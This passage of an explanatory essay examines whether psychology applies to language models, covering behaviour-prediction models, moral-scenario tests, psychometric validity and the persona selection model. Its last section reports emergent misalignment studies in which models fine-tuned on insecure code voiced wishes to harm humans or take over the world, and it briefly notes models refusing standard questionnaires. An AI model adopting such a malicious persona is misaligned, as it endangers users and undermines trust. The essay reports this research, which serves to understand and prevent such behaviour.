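The placeholders replaced, for example, the number of points a participant had won with "some points". This removed all of the models' advantage, though it would have made little difference if they had relied only on earlier choices. The results don't measure exactly how much each kind of information contributes, because the models had never trained on altered transcripts. A score below zero means worse than random guessing, so part of the fall may be due to the unfamiliar format. The small effect of removing the instructions is less reassuring, since a human participant would often be lost without them.

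Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur at predicting new participants' behavior in experiments from the training data. Size mattered much more in 18 experiments outside the training data. Only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat a Qwen3 base model with 14 billion parameters on these, although all 14 had beaten it on the familiar experiments. Fine-tuning a small model on human data is therefore an effective way to predict how other people will behave in the same tasks, but a less reliable way to predict what people will do in a new one.

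They propose a modest use for such models, which is to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment. If a theory predicts 60% of choices and a fine-tuned model predicts 75%, the theory is missing some regularity in behaviour. If both predict 60%, the remaining variation may be noise.

Chiron, a model that appeared in November 2026, covers more of social science. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained it on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments to estimate people's psychological traits, predict their individual answers, and simulate how whole groups respond. Across 29 areas of behaviour, Chiron predicted individual answers with an accuracy of 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for the most capable general-purpose models.

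The difference was much larger in simulated experiments. Ye and colleagues compared the simulated effects with those in published studies kept out of the training data. Chiron's estimates of Cohen's d were off by 0.224 on average, while those of the frontier models were off by between 1.254 and 3.895. Ye and colleagues cite earlier research that traces such exaggerated effects to answers that vary too little, which was also GPT-3.5's problem. For example, if a treatment raises people's ratings by half a point and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, d is 0.33. A model that reproduces the half point exactly but whose answers have a standard deviation of 0.2 would produce a d of 2.5.

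Chiron's developers trained it to avoid this partly with artificial respondents. Participants' individual answers are seldom public, so the developers generated answers that matched the published averages, standard deviations and effects. Chiron is a clear improvement, but its average error of 0.224 is still larger than many real effects in psychology, including the 0.18 that Many Labs 2 found for being called on in class. A researcher could use Chiron to guess the direction of an effect, which it got right 90.5% of the time, but not to decide whether a small effect exists.

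### Changing the meaning with a few letters

Some of the most striking similarities reported between models and people are in moral judgement. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of .95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and human ratings. They took this as a sign that models might replace human participants in some studies. But the scenarios came from published research, and in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) suspected that the model did well because its training data contained similar text.

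They took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words in each, so that the text stayed almost the same but the meaning changed. In one original, a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him". In the new version, the person does it "to shave him". Altogether, 374 Americans rated either the original or the changed scenarios from −4, extremely unethical, to +4, extremely ethical. The researchers also put each scenario to four models ten times. These are some of the average ratings:

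| Original and changed scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing the lift on an elderly neighbour → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

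People came to see the beard-cutting as roughly neutral, while GPT-4o-mini condemned it almost as strongly as before. The model did respond to the change from cats to rats, although it still disapproved of killing the rats.

The overall results show the same problem to different degrees:

| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, changed | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
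| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |
| People | – | – | 2.20 |

The correlations for the original scenarios were nearly perfect, which confirms Dillion and colleagues' result, but all of them fell sharply after the changes. Centaur did no better than the Llama model it came from, so training on 160 experiments did not help here. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise to text with similar wording rather than to situations with similar meaning.

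That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Llama and Centaur shifted their ratings by more than half as much as people did, and their correlations with people remained well above zero. Many of the changed scenarios are also bizarre, and people disagreed about them more than about the originals. The experiment does show that a correlation of .99 on familiar scenarios doesn't guarantee a similar correlation on new ones, even when a new scenario differs from a familiar one by a single letter.

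It is unclear whether current frontier models still fail in this way. Schröder and colleagues tested none of the most capable models of 2025, let alone those of late 2026. They note that mistakes with negations and opposites have become less common as models have grown, so a newer model would probably distinguish shaming from shaving. But its ratings could still differ from people's. The frontier models that Ye and colleagues tested in 2026 greatly misjudged the size of experimental effects, which suggests that understanding a text better does not automatically make a model respond to it as people do.

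Running the same 30 scenarios on a newer model would not fully answer the question, because the scenarios have been public since 2025 and may be in the model's training data, along with the human ratings. A convincing test would need newly written changes and new human participants.

### Matching responses and shared mental processes

Even if a model passed such a test, this would not show that it judges actions in the same way as people, because different mechanisms can produce correlated responses. Lin calls inferring a shared mechanism from such a correlation the "alignment as explanation" fallacy.

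In the beard scenario, a person might condemn the act after imagining the elder's humiliation, while a model might condemn it because the words for attacking an old man's beard usually appear near words of disapproval. Both rate the original scenario about −3 or −4, so only the change to "shave" distinguishes the two explanations. Agreement is therefore better evidence of a shared process when it persists after changes that researchers chose because rival explanations predict different results.

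Models and people can reach the same interpretation of a sentence through different processes. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, and the sentence means that old people operate the boat. Most readers first take "the old man" as a unit, get stuck and have to start again. The probabilities that language models assign to the words imply only slight difficulty. Oh and Linzen suggest this may be because a model can keep several possible structures available at once. People also often accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because "table" interferes with their memory of "keys". Models make this mistake much less often.

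When researchers restrict a model's access to earlier words, its probabilities usually fit human reading times better. This is more informative than a correlation alone because it identifies a specific difference between models and people, the strength of short-term memory, and shows that reducing this difference makes the model more human-like.

How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, distinguishes two standards. Some researchers accept a model whose inner workings they do not understand if its results have proved reliable. Others also require evidence that its internal processing corresponds to that of people, because a flawed procedure can produce correct results. The first standard is reasonable for researchers piloting an experiment they will later run on people, but a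 claim that a model shares a human mental process has to meet the second.

There is a little evidence of the second kind for Centaur. Binz and colleagues used its internal activity to predict brain scans of people playing a decision game and of others reading sentences, and found that fine-tuning on choices improved the predictions. But for the sentences, the average correlation rose by only 0.007. Predicting brain activity also doesn't show that the model and the brain perform the same computation.

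A model can help psychologists explain behaviour even if it doesn't share the processes behind it. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products using the ratings of four experts, some more reliable than others. An AI system proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule missed, in which people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers changed the rule so that people weigh both considerations at once, and the revised rule fitted the data as well as Centaur did. Centaur helped by showing where the first rule failed, but the explanation was the revised rule, which psychologists can read and test.

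When an assistant answers differently from people, that is also weak evidence about what the model learned from human text, because post-training and the form of the question affect its answers. A base model may predict a human error that its post-trained version avoids, although both come from the same pretraining. As the previous section showed, a model can also estimate the spread of opinion in a group fairly well but fail to reproduce that spread when it answers as members of the group.

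## Do personality and attitude tests measure the same thing in a model?

The experiments in the previous section compared what models and people do. Psychologists also use questionnaires to infer traits, such as extraversion, from people's answers. A model will rate a questionnaire's statements from 1 to 5 too, and averaging those ratings gives an "extraversion score", but the reasons for trusting such a score come from studies of people.

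Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Psychometrics* that personality and attitude tests are worth trying on language models. The training corpus contains "sediments of the personalities, values, beliefs, and biases" of the people who wrote it, and they expect a model to acquire some of these inadvertently. They use the word "traits" metaphorically and don't suggest that a model has an inner life. They claim that a model's answers to a questionnaire could reveal tendencies that also affect its other output. If so, a short test could replace a lot of expensive testing.

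### How psychologists validate a questionnaire

Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence before they trust a questionnaire. One is reliability. A person should score about the same on a reworded version, and statements about the same trait should go together, so that people who agree with one tend to agree with the others. Cronbach's alpha summarises this second property. If a scale has k statements and the average correlation between any two of them is r, alpha is approximately:

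alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For 12 statements with an average correlation of .3, alpha is 3.6 / 4.3, or .84. Psychologists usually accept values of .70 or more.

Scores should also relate to scores on other tests as theory predicts. Scores on two extraversion questionnaires should correlate strongly, which psychologists call convergent validity. Extraversion scores should correlate much less with scores for other traits, which they call discriminant validity.

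Factor analysis uses the correlations among all the statements to estimate how many underlying dimensions, or factors, could have produced them and which statements belong to each factor. Most personality questionnaires are based on the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. The answers to such a questionnaire should therefore fall into five groups.

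Finally, the scores should agree with what people do outside the test. This property, called ecological validity, matters most to anyone using the scores to predict behaviour.

### Why equal scores can mean different things

The simplest factor model describes the answer to one statement:

**item score = intercept + loading × trait + error**

The intercept is the average answer of someone with an average level of the trait. The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, and the error covers everything else that affects the answer. Suppose four groups respond to "I talk to a lot of people at parties" on a scale from 1 to 5. The trait is extraversion, in standard deviations from the human average:

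| Group | Intercept | Loading | Extraversion implied by a score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| B | 3 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| C | 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 0 | Unknown |

In group A, a score of 4 on the statement indicates a fairly extraverted person. The statement is a weaker sign of extraversion in group B, so the same score there indicates an extremely extraverted person. Everyone in group C tends to agree more, so a 4 indicates average extraversion. In group D, the answer is unrelated to extraversion. A model that agrees with most statements would look like group D, and its average score of 4 would be easy to mistake for a sociable personality.

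Measurement invariance means the same equation holds in both populations. Psychologists test it in steps. Metric invariance requires equal loadings, scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, and the strictest form also requires equal error variance. Comparing average scores requires at least scalar invariance, as groups A and C show.

Invariance can also fail between groups of people. *Personality traits across countries* reports that the Big Five structure appears in countries as different as Japan, Germany and Canada. But in 2013, Gurven and colleagues could not reproduce it among the Tsimane, indigenous farmers in the Bolivian Amazon. They found only two factors, pro-sociality (similar to agreeableness) and industriousness (similar to conscientiousness). *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache* (Bailey, Walker and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar result from Paraguay.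 Answers from 110 Ache did not fit the Big Five, and on three of the five traits, people's descriptions of themselves did not correlate with other people's descriptions of them.

The Tsimane and the Ache have personalities, so a failure of invariance does not show that a population lacks the trait. *Position* (2025) makes the same point about models. Researchers cannot prove that a model has no personality, but they can test whether the structure behind a questionnaire explains the model's answers as well as it explains human answers. If it doesn't, either the test is flawed or personality, if models have one at all, works differently in them.

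The Big Five fits best in the literate populations that write most of the web. A model could therefore reproduce the Big Five structure partly because its training data leaves out people like the Tsimane, which complicates comparing models with "people" in general.

### Testing sexism, racism and morality

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) checked three attitude tests for reliability, expected correlations and agreement with behaviour. One of them, Markus Strohmaier, had also worked on the paper by Pellert and colleagues. The 17 models ranged from the small Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro and included Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments. The tests were:

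- the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, with 22 statements such as "Women are too easily offended"
- the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale, with eight questions about Black Americans
- the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire, with 30 items on care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity

Each model answered every item separately, in five runs. Jung and colleagues then repeated the tests with reworded items, with the answer options in reverse order, and with a question mark instead of a colon after "Your answer". The table gives the share of answers that stayed the same, averaged over the 17 models:

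| Change | Sexism | Racism | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | 57% | 62% | 63% |
| Reversed answer options | 65% | 62% | 58% |
| Different punctuation | 92% | 89% | 88% |

The similar results in the first two rows should be judged differently. Rewording also changes some people's answers, so Jung and colleagues had 150 Americans take both versions and kept the 144 who passed the attention checks. Most models were about as consistent as these people, so their reliability under rewording was acceptable. Reversing the options has little or no effect on people, so a model that changes two answers in five when the options are reversed has failed the reliability test.

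The averages also hide large differences. On the sexism test, Qwen 2.5 14B kept 91% of its answers when the options were reversed, while Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19%, about what random guessing among six options would produce. On the racism test, Gemma 3 1B kept all its answers when the punctuation changed but none when the order changed. A model that picked options by their place in the list would behave this way, and its answers would look perfectly reliable to a researcher who varied only the punctuation.

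The models' scores were related to one another roughly as people's are. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (a rank correlation of .47). Those that endorsed authority more tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection (.43), and those that endorsed fairness more tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−.37). These correlations are only weak support for a human-like pattern, because with 17 respondents a correlation has to reach about .48 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and models from the same company are hardly independent respondents.

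### Comparing the scores with behaviour

To test ecological validity, Jung and colleagues gave 16 of the models practical tasks. They left out Centaur because it did not follow the instructions well enough.

For the sexism test, each model wrote 48 reference letters, half for a woman called Kelly and half for a man called Joseph, with the same ages and occupations. Software counted words that earlier research had linked to gender stereotypes, such as "confident" and "brilliant" for men and "warm" and "hardworking" for women. The score is an average of odds ratios, and a score above 1 means the letters follow the stereotypes. All 16 models scored between 1.42 and 1.75.

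In the racism test, users who described themselves as white or Black asked where to live in ten American cities, and the model chose five neighbourhoods from a list of 20. Each neighbourhood's score was the sum of seven indicators, including income, rent and unemployment, each measured in standard deviations. Qwen 2.5 72B recommended neighbourhoods to white users that scored on average 3.21 points higher than those it recommended to Black users, an average of nearly half a standard deviation per indicator. The gap was 0.01 for Gemma 3 1B and above 0.8 for every other model.

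For morality, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas. In one, an employee has to decide whether to tell colleagues about an event after the boss deliberately left them out. GPT-4o labeled whether the advice upheld the relevant value, and its labels matched those of human judges on 88% of a sample of 100.

If the tests worked as they do in people, models with higher scores would show more of the corresponding behaviour. Jung and colleagues found only weak positive or negative correlations for the moral values. For sexism and racism, they found negative correlations, which they describe as "weak-to-strong". Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote the most stereotyped letters of all the models. A company that used the tests to find the least biased model could therefore choose one of the most biased.

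The sexism result is less reliable than the others because of how the letters were scored. The published list of stereotypically female words contains "her" and "him" but not "his", so "her paintings" adds to a woman's count while "his paintings" adds nothing to a man's. This raises every model's score, and some differences between models may only reflect how often they use pronouns.

The negative correlation for racism may come from differences in how much the models have learned. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the test but give more unequal housing advice. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap in the neighbourhood index rose from 0.86 to 1.83, 2.66 and 3.21 as the models got larger. Larger models have probably learned more about which answers to a racism questionnaire are acceptable and which neighbourhoods are mostly white. A very small model has too little information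 about Chicago to vary its housing advice much by race. Even if this explanation is right, the test is no more useful for predicting the advice.

### Looking for the human factors

Jung and colleagues did not use factor analysis, because they doubted that a handful of models was a proper sample. Others created larger samples from single models. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) did this for the Big Five in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

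Questionnaires often include opposite statements, such as one that says the person is extraverted and another that says they are introverted, and reverse the scoring of the second. Someone who answers 4 to both on a five-point scale gets scores of 4 and 2, and the difference measures their tendency to agree regardless of content. The average difference was close to zero among 1,015,342 people who took a 50-item test online, compared with 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4 had a stronger tendency to agree than 89% of the people, which is unusual but still within the human range.

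Sühr and colleagues then gave the models a newer questionnaire, the BFI-2, which has 12 statements for each of the Big Five. Each model completed it 100 times, as 100 different personas. In human data the statements form five clear groups, but no model produced this pattern. The table compares Cronbach's alpha with the fit of the five-factor model, where 1 is perfect and .95 is the usual standard:

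| | Average alpha | Fit of five factors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | .94 | .32 |
| GPT-3.5 | .72 | .36 |
| GPT-4 | .92 | .58 |
| People | .87 | .71 |

The human figure for fit comes from a different Big Five questionnaire, and it also falls short of the standard. Personality tests rarely fit a strict five-factor model well. But Soto and John, who designed the BFI-2, found that human answers fitted acceptably or nearly so under a more detailed factor model with three facets per trait and an allowance for agreeing too readily. When Sühr and colleagues tried the same factor model on the language models' answers, the software could not find a solution.

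A high alpha shows that the statements in a scale go together, but not that they form a group separate from the other statements. Suppose that some personas give favourable answers throughout and others do not, so that every one of the 60 statements, after reverse scoring, correlates .4 with every other. Each 12-statement scale would then have a high alpha, .89, even though all five scales measure the same factor, something like "answers favourably".

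Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) used a different personality model in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*: HEXACO, which has six traits, including honesty-humility. They gave 365 people in the UK a 60-item HEXACO test and a 42-item test of "dark" traits, such as sadistic cruelty. They also gave both tests about 400 times to each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words, instead of using personas.

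The human answers mostly fell into plausible groups, but formed seven factors instead of six. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. The other two models' answers to the dark-trait test had too little in common to support any factors. On the HEXACO test, the largest factor in both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored statements. The models' answers therefore depended more on how a statement was phrased than on which trait it described.

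GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on average for sadistic cruelty, but this is poor evidence of hidden sadism because its cruelty scores also rose with its honesty-humility scores (a correlation of .40). In people, cruelty scores fell as honesty-humility scores rose (−.33).

### Studies that support the tests

The most thorough favourable study is *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues tested 18 models. They combined 50 short biographies with five versions of the instructions and five versions of the answer options to make 1,250 prompts. For each prompt, a model rated 419 items from two Big Five questionnaires and 11 related tests.

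In the best models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of .90. Correlations between different traits were about .5 lower. Scores on the related tests also followed the expected pattern in the larger instruction-tuned models. For example, agreeable answers went with low aggression, and neurotic answers went with negative emotions.

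In base models, scores on the two questionnaires were almost uncorrelated, with average correlations between −.01 and .05. By contrast, in the previous section's experiments, base models predicted human choices better than their post-trained versions did. If pretraining alone gave a model a stable personality that these tests could measure, some sign of it should have appeared here. But the correlations may also be low because base models don't reliably follow the instruction to answer as the person in the biography. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the abilities behind following instructions and understanding language also help models to imitate personality.

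They then compared test scores with behaviour. They told four models to be, for example, "extremely" talkative or "a bit" lazy, with nine levels for each trait, and had the models take the test and write social media posts. Software that estimates personality from text rated the posts. On average, the test scores correlated .67 with these ratings, compared with .38 in earlier research on people.

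This result need not contradict Jung and colleagues, because the two studies compare different things. When a prompt tells a model to be extremely talkative, the instruction changes both its test answers and its posts, so the two will agree if the model follows it. The people whose data produced the .38 had no such instruction. Jung and colleagues gave the models no personas and asked whether existing differences between them would carry over from tests to tasks. A questionnaire can therefore be a good check of whether a model is playing an assigned character even if it is a poor guide to how the model behaves as its usual assistant.

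*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) explicitly measures assigned characters. It used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical test with 567 true-or-false statements. The researchers gave models 100 everyday personas and added descriptions of psychological problems at different strengths. In a strong description of depression, for instance, the persona evaluates their own prospects negatively. Among large instruction-tuned models, strong descriptions raised the relevant score in 98% to 100% of cases. Alpha was mostly around .8, similar to its value in people.

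Vasiliuk and colleagues take this as evidence that the test is valid for models. It shows that the models understand the descriptions and answer accordingly. But the description of a depressed persona closely resembles the statements on the depression scale, so a model could give the expected answers just by staying consistent with its prompt. The scores also are not comparable with human scores. The models' averages differed so much from human averages that the researchers set the scale using 41 models, so a high depression score is high relative to other models and does not indicate a clinical level of depression.

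The test's built-in checks for careless answering worked well. The researchers used them to exclude Falcon-7B, which had answered "true" 96% of the time, and to flag other models whose answers contradicted each other. These checks seem to transfer from humans to models because they detect inconsistent answers without assuming anything about the cause.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested attitudes to technology instead of personality, in a paper also called *AI Psychometrics*. Their 13 statements were about whether Amazon's product recommendations are useful and easy to use, and whether the respondent intends to buy from Amazon again. They compared 248 Amazon customers with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3. All the loadings were above the usual threshold of .50 except one of Llama 2's, and GPT-4o's alphas were all above .90.

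They conclude that the models also match people in how the attitudes relate to each other, because usefulness and ease of use both predicted the intention to buy. The strengths of these relationships were reversed, though. The coefficients below show how strongly each attitude predicted the intention when the other stayed the same:

| | Usefulness | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|
| People | .22 | .65 |
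| GPT-3.5 | .39 | .11 |
| GPT-4o | .46 | .30 |
| Llama 2 | .30 | .21 |
| Llama 3 | .46 | .19 |

A company that surveyed the models instead of customers would conclude that it should make recommendations more useful, but the customers' answers suggest making them easier to use. All 13 statements are also worded positively, so a general tendency to agree would make the answers correlate. Reverse-scored statements, like those that caused problems in the personality tests, would have revealed such a tendency.

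### One respondent or a population?

These studies disagree partly because they use different samples. A model that answers the same question repeatedly often gives the same answer every time, and a higher temperature may not help much. Factor analysis needs answers that vary, so each team had to create the variation somehow:

| Study | What differed between "respondents" | Number per model |
|---|---|---|
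| Peereboom and colleagues | Temperature | About 400 |
| Sühr and colleagues | Personas, or the first answer | 100 |
| Serapio-García and colleagues | Biographies and wording | 1,250 |
| Vasiliuk and colleagues | Personas and described problems | 4,500 |
| Li and colleagues | A random first answer | 500 |
| Jung and colleagues | The model itself | 1 |

The results depend on how a study varies its respondents. In the factor model, a scale's reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the trait, and the rest comes from error. Suppose the error variance is 0.25. If the respondents' traits have a variance of 1, reliability is 1 / 1.25, or .80. If the respondents are more alike and the trait variance is only 0.1, reliability falls to 0.1 / 0.35, or .29, even though the test and the model are the same. Vasiliuk and colleagues created large differences in the traits they measured.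 Temperature mostly adds random error, so Peereboom and colleagues might have found no sensible factors even if GPT-4 had a stable personality.

Li and colleagues' method creates consistency in another way. They filled in the first answer at random, then showed the model all its earlier answers before each new one. If the first answer was a 7, a model that stays consistent will probably choose high numbers for similar statements. Sühr and colleagues also tried fixing the first answer, but on the BFI-2 this reproduced even less of the human structure than personas did. The method therefore seems to work better on short questionnaires with similar statements.

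Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) provide the most direct evidence that the sample matters in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tests with two kinds of persona. One kind described everyday life in a few random sentences, and the other listed the age, sex, education, job and other characteristics of real participants in a British survey. GPT-4 reached an acceptable alpha on all 13 scales with the everyday personas, but on only four with the realistic ones. With both kinds, different Big Five traits correlated more strongly with each other than they do in people, as they would if one general tendency affected all the scales. The low alphas with realistic personas are discouraging for social research, because silicon sampling uses personas of that kind.

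These choices reflect a dispute about whether a model is like one person or a population. Pellert and colleagues and Jung and colleagues treat each model as an individual with its own profile. Serapio-García and colleagues, and Sühr and colleagues in their persona experiments, treat a model as a population from which different prompts draw different respondents. Peereboom and colleagues also assume a population, because a model learns from text by countless people, but they acknowledge that this may be wrong. If a model is an individual, testing it repeatedly can't validate a questionnaire, just as nobody could discover the Big Five by testing one person 400 times.

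Two measures can correlate one way across people and the opposite way within one person. Faster typists tend to make fewer mistakes because they are more skilled, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Peereboom and colleagues argue that honesty and dark traits should still correlate negatively within an individual, but this doesn't follow from the pattern across people. Psychologists have a similar debate about personality. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* describes the argument that the Big Five may characterise a group without characterising any individual in it, though it does not fully accept this.

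*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) treats each model as an individual in a sample and uses a questionnaire written for models. The researchers found five factors that stayed stable when they split the data and, in most cases, when they left out a single developer's models. None of the factors clearly matched a Big Five trait. Direct questions and questions about scenarios ranked the models in unrelated orders (an average correlation of −.07). Models evidently differ in stable ways, but the differences a test finds depend heavily on the question format.

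Whether researchers treat a model as an individual or a population should depend on the claim they are testing. If they want to know whether one company's assistant is more sexist than another's, they are comparing individuals and need evidence from many assistants. To simulate a survey, they need a population and have to show that the personas differ from each other as real people do. Success at one of these tasks is not evidence of success at the other, as the contrast between the social media posts and the reference letters shows.

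### Socially desirable answers

People's questionnaire answers often make them look better than they are, and models' answers show the same bias. All three GPT models that Peereboom and colleagues tested scored higher than people on extraversion, agreeableness and openness. The realistic personas in Petrov and colleagues' study also tended to give desirable answers on every Big Five trait.

Psychologists reduce this problem in people by asking less obvious questions or adding scales that detect suspiciously virtuous answers. It is harder to deal with in language models because developers train them to be helpful and inoffensive. In the factor model, such training could raise the intercepts of favourable statements. It could also bring the loadings close to zero if it makes a language model give the approved answer in every context. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement like "Women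 are too easily offended" may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. That would explain how a model could reject every sexist statement and still write biased letters.

*AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports high refusal rates when researchers give models human scales unchanged, and it uses a light role-playing prompt to reduce refusals. The prompt produces more answers, but those answers may describe the role more than the assistant that refused.

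### Questions the model has seen before

Many questionnaires are freely available online, along with their scoring instructions and decades of papers about them, so their items are probably in the training data. Unlike a leaked exam, a personality test has no correct answers to memorise, but a model can learn which statements measure the same trait and which traits usually go together.

Language models do seem to capture how personality traits relate to each other. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024) used models to judge the relationships between words describing personality, and found a structure close to that of human perception. Sühr and colleagues' models did not show this structure when they answered questionnaires themselves. A model can capture how a trait works without responding as someone with that trait would. Models showed a similar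 gap with opinions, estimating a group's views better than they expressed them in character.

Contamination is a bigger concern for the favourable results than for the failures. A model trained on text about the Big Five could give agreeable personas low aggression scores because the literature links the two. Peereboom and colleagues avoided the problem for two of their models by using a dark-trait test published in December 2021, three months after those models' training data ended. Jung and colleagues' reworded items also reduce it, because the exact sentences were new. But neither precaution removes what a model has learned about sexism, cruelty or extraversion from the rest of its training data, which it needs in order to understand the questions.

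## Why might human psychology predict models anyway?

Even if a personality questionnaire measures little in a model, theories about people might still predict what the model will do. Someone who knows that a colleague is resentful can guess how he will behave in situations that no test covers. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argue that similar reasoning works for AI assistants. They don't claim the idea is original, and they credit Andreas (2022), Shanahan and colleagues (2023) and the pseudonymous writers janus (2022) and nostalgebraist (2025), among others.

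### Predicting text by modelling characters

The argument starts with pretraining, which rewards abilities that help a model predict text. A model that can multiply will predict the next line of a worked multiplication better than one that can't, and a model that keeps track of what characters believe and want will predict a story better. Marks and colleagues give an example of a story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and David writes a lukewarm reference. The ending makes sense only given what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

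Predicting forum threads and speeches requires the same skill, except that the characters are real people. Pretraining should therefore produce a model that can simulate many different personas, including real people, fictional people and AI systems.

If a text begins as a conversation with a helpful assistant, a base model will continue it with plausibly helpful replies. Developers once built simple assistants this way, in one case by starting the text with 14 sample conversations. According to the persona selection model, language models still work this way after post-training, which selects and refines one character. Marks and colleagues call this character the Assistant and hold that its traits largely determine how the product behaves.

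On this view, psychological concepts apply to the Assistant, not to the program that produces its lines. A reader can attribute David's reference to his ambition without assuming the software is ambitious.

### What bad code implies about its author

The persona selection model also predicts that if developers further train a language model to give a certain response, the Assistant will become more like the sort of character who would respond that way.

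Marks and colleagues' main example is an experiment that Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They trained models to answer ordinary programming requests with code containing security flaws. The models then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to general misconduct "emergent misalignment." Training on incorrect medical advice has a similar effect. Marks and colleagues explain both results by what the training responses imply about their author, since a person who slips flaws into a client's code is more likely than most to be malicious.

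One version of this explanation treats training as updating the probabilities of different hypotheses about who is speaking. Suppose a model initially gives a 99% probability to an honest programmer and 1% to a malicious one. The honest programmer writes flawed code 5% of the time, by accident, and the malicious one 50% of the time. Each flawed example then multiplies the odds of malice by ten. But if the user has openly asked for flawed code, both programmers would supply it, and the example says nothing about which of them is speaking:

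| Flawed examples seen | Probability of malice, code not requested | Probability of malice, code requested |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 1% |
| 3 | 91% | 1% |

Experimental results match the last column. When researchers kept the insecure code but changed the prompts to request it explicitly, the models did not become broadly misaligned. The code was the same in both cases, so exposure to bad code cannot by itself explain the broad misalignment. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. They think the literal version of the theory, in which training only updates such probabilities, is somewhat too strong.

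Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the insecure-code training on four models. GPT-4o scored each model's answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100, where higher is better behaved:

| | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3 | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5 | 89 | 84 | 54 |

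Secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so fine-tuning of any kind probably accounts for part of their decline. Insecure code lowered scores much more in every case.

Costa and Vicente doubt that a change of character is the full explanation. They asked the models to answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different personas. GPT-4o gave one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Each persona's answers to the same question also became less consistent across attempts. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice had a similar but milder effect on two Qwen models. None of the four original models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge.

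Researchers have concluded that harmful training makes the Assistant darker and also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. Psychology might predict how a malicious assistant behaves, but it doesn't obviously explain why the same training should make unrelated personas cruder and less stable.

### Emotions that nobody trained

Assistants also express emotions that their developers apparently did not ask for. Claude models express distress when users repeatedly request harmful material, and joy when they solve a difficult programming problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly encourage emotional language. They attribute it to the model predicting what a human in the Assistant's position would express.

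The Gemini case is more persuasive, because training for success at the game would be unlikely to reward panic that leads to worse play. But outsiders cannot check everything that a company's post-training rewards, so it is hard to rule out that the panic is a side effect of some other reward.

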